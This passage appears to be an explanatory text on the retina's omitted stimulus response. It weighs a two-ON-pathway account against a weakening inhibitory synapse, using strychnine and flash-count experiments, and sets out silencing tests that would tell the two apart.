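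If a response recovers after part of the circuit is damaged, that part can wrongly seem unnecessary, because the remaining circuit may have changed to produce the response in a new way. Brief, reversible silencing leaves less time for this compensation, while permanent damage gives downstream circuits time to settle. The evidence is more convincing when both methods agree.

Even a clean effect may reveal little about a cell's function. Hu and colleagues cite the long history of research on face-selective neurons, in which studies using damage, drugs and electrical stimulation showed that these neurons are involved in perceiving faces but not what they compute.

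### The nearest test of the three-pathway account

No published experiment appears to have silenced the bipolar cells that the three-pathway account of the omitted stimulus response requires. The strychnine experiment by Ebert and colleagues comes closest. The burst's timing stopped following the flash rate under strychnine in the 12 ganglion cells they analysed, which counts against the account, at least in mice.

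Strychnine reached the whole retina and probably raised the background activity of many cells. Ebert and colleagues argue that such a general change might make every burst earlier but would not remove the dependence on flash rate. That seems reasonable, though they did not test it separately. They also tried gabazine, which blocks a different class of inhibitory signals, but its effects varied too much between experiments to support a conclusion.

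The evidence from salamanders, the species the retina model is based on, is incomplete. According to Ebert and colleagues, Schwartz and Berry had earlier found that blocking amacrine inhibition had no effect on the omitted stimulus response. But Schwartz and Berry checked only whether the burst occurred, not whether its timing still followed the flash rate. The burst also survived in the mouse, so the two results are compatible.

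The rival explanation isn't established either. Ebert and colleagues' circuit model has 19 parameters, and they hand-tuned the ones that control the synapse's weakening to reproduce the timing, so the match is not independent evidence. They also had no way to stop the synapse from weakening without changing its strength. The better evidence is a prediction they later confirmed. In the model, a shorter series of flashes gives the synapse too little time to settle, so the burst should be smaller and its timing should follow the flash rate less closely. With 5 flashes instead of 12, the burst was smaller at all but the lowest flash rate, and each extra 10 milliseconds between flashes delayed the burst by 6.9 milliseconds instead of 8.4.

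### Turning a subcircuit into an experiment

The researcher first finds a real cell type that matches the channel, using recordings like those of the 43 interneurons, then sets the channel to zero in the full network and reruns the stimulus under several conditions. With the made-up numbers used earlier to explain the timing of the omitted stimulus response, removing the early ON pathway makes the burst peak at moment 2 after both the fast and the slow series, and removing the late one makes it peak at moment 1 after both. If either type of cell is silenced, the timing of the burst should therefore no longer depend on the flash rate.

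The prediction should also include a response that stays the same. In the 2019 circuit, an OFF channel produces the small responses to the regular flashes, so silencing an ON type should not change them. If they disappear too, the manipulation has probably affected more than its target.

An experiment is most informative where rival explanations predict different results. Tanaka and colleagues propose using a network to search for stimuli for which its predictions differ from those of a simpler model, and the same reasoning applies to choosing which cells to silence. The table compares the 2019 circuit, interpreted as purely excitatory, with the weakening synapse.

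| Manipulation | Two ON pathways with different delays | Inhibitory synapse that weakens with use |
|---|---|---|
| Block all ON bipolar cells with APB | The burst disappears | The burst disappears |
| Silence only the early ON type | The timing stops following the flash rate | The burst may weaken, but its timing still follows the flash rate |
| Block glycine signals with strychnine | The timing still follows the flash rate | The timing stops following the flash rate |
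| Use 5 flashes instead of 12 | No change | A smaller burst, with timing that follows the flash rate less closely |

APB is the easiest of these manipulations to interpret, but it is the least useful here because both explanations predict the same result. It might be more useful for testing the 2023 version of the circuit, in which an OFF channel supplies part of the burst. That part should survive the drug unless it is too weak to pass the later thresholds by itself. Running the network without its ON channels would show which outcome to expect.

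Silencing only the early ON type would be the most direct test. If the cells were reliably silent and the timing of the burst still tracked the flash rate, the two-pathway explanation of the timing would be wrong for those ganglion cells. But this test requires a way to control one type of bipolar cell without affecting the others, so repeating the strychnine experiment in salamanders, at several flash rates, would be much easier. If the shift in timing disappeared there too, defenders of the purely excitatory account could no longer appeal to the difference between species.

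Comparing 5 flashes with 12 requires no drugs. At rates up to 12 flashes per second, the network's 400-millisecond window holds at most five flashes, so its response at the time of the burst must be the same after either series. In mice, at 10 flashes per second, the burst was clearly smaller after 5 flashes than after 12. If salamander ganglion cells show the same difference, their circuit has a longer memory than the network, and no choice of channels within that network could fully explain the response.
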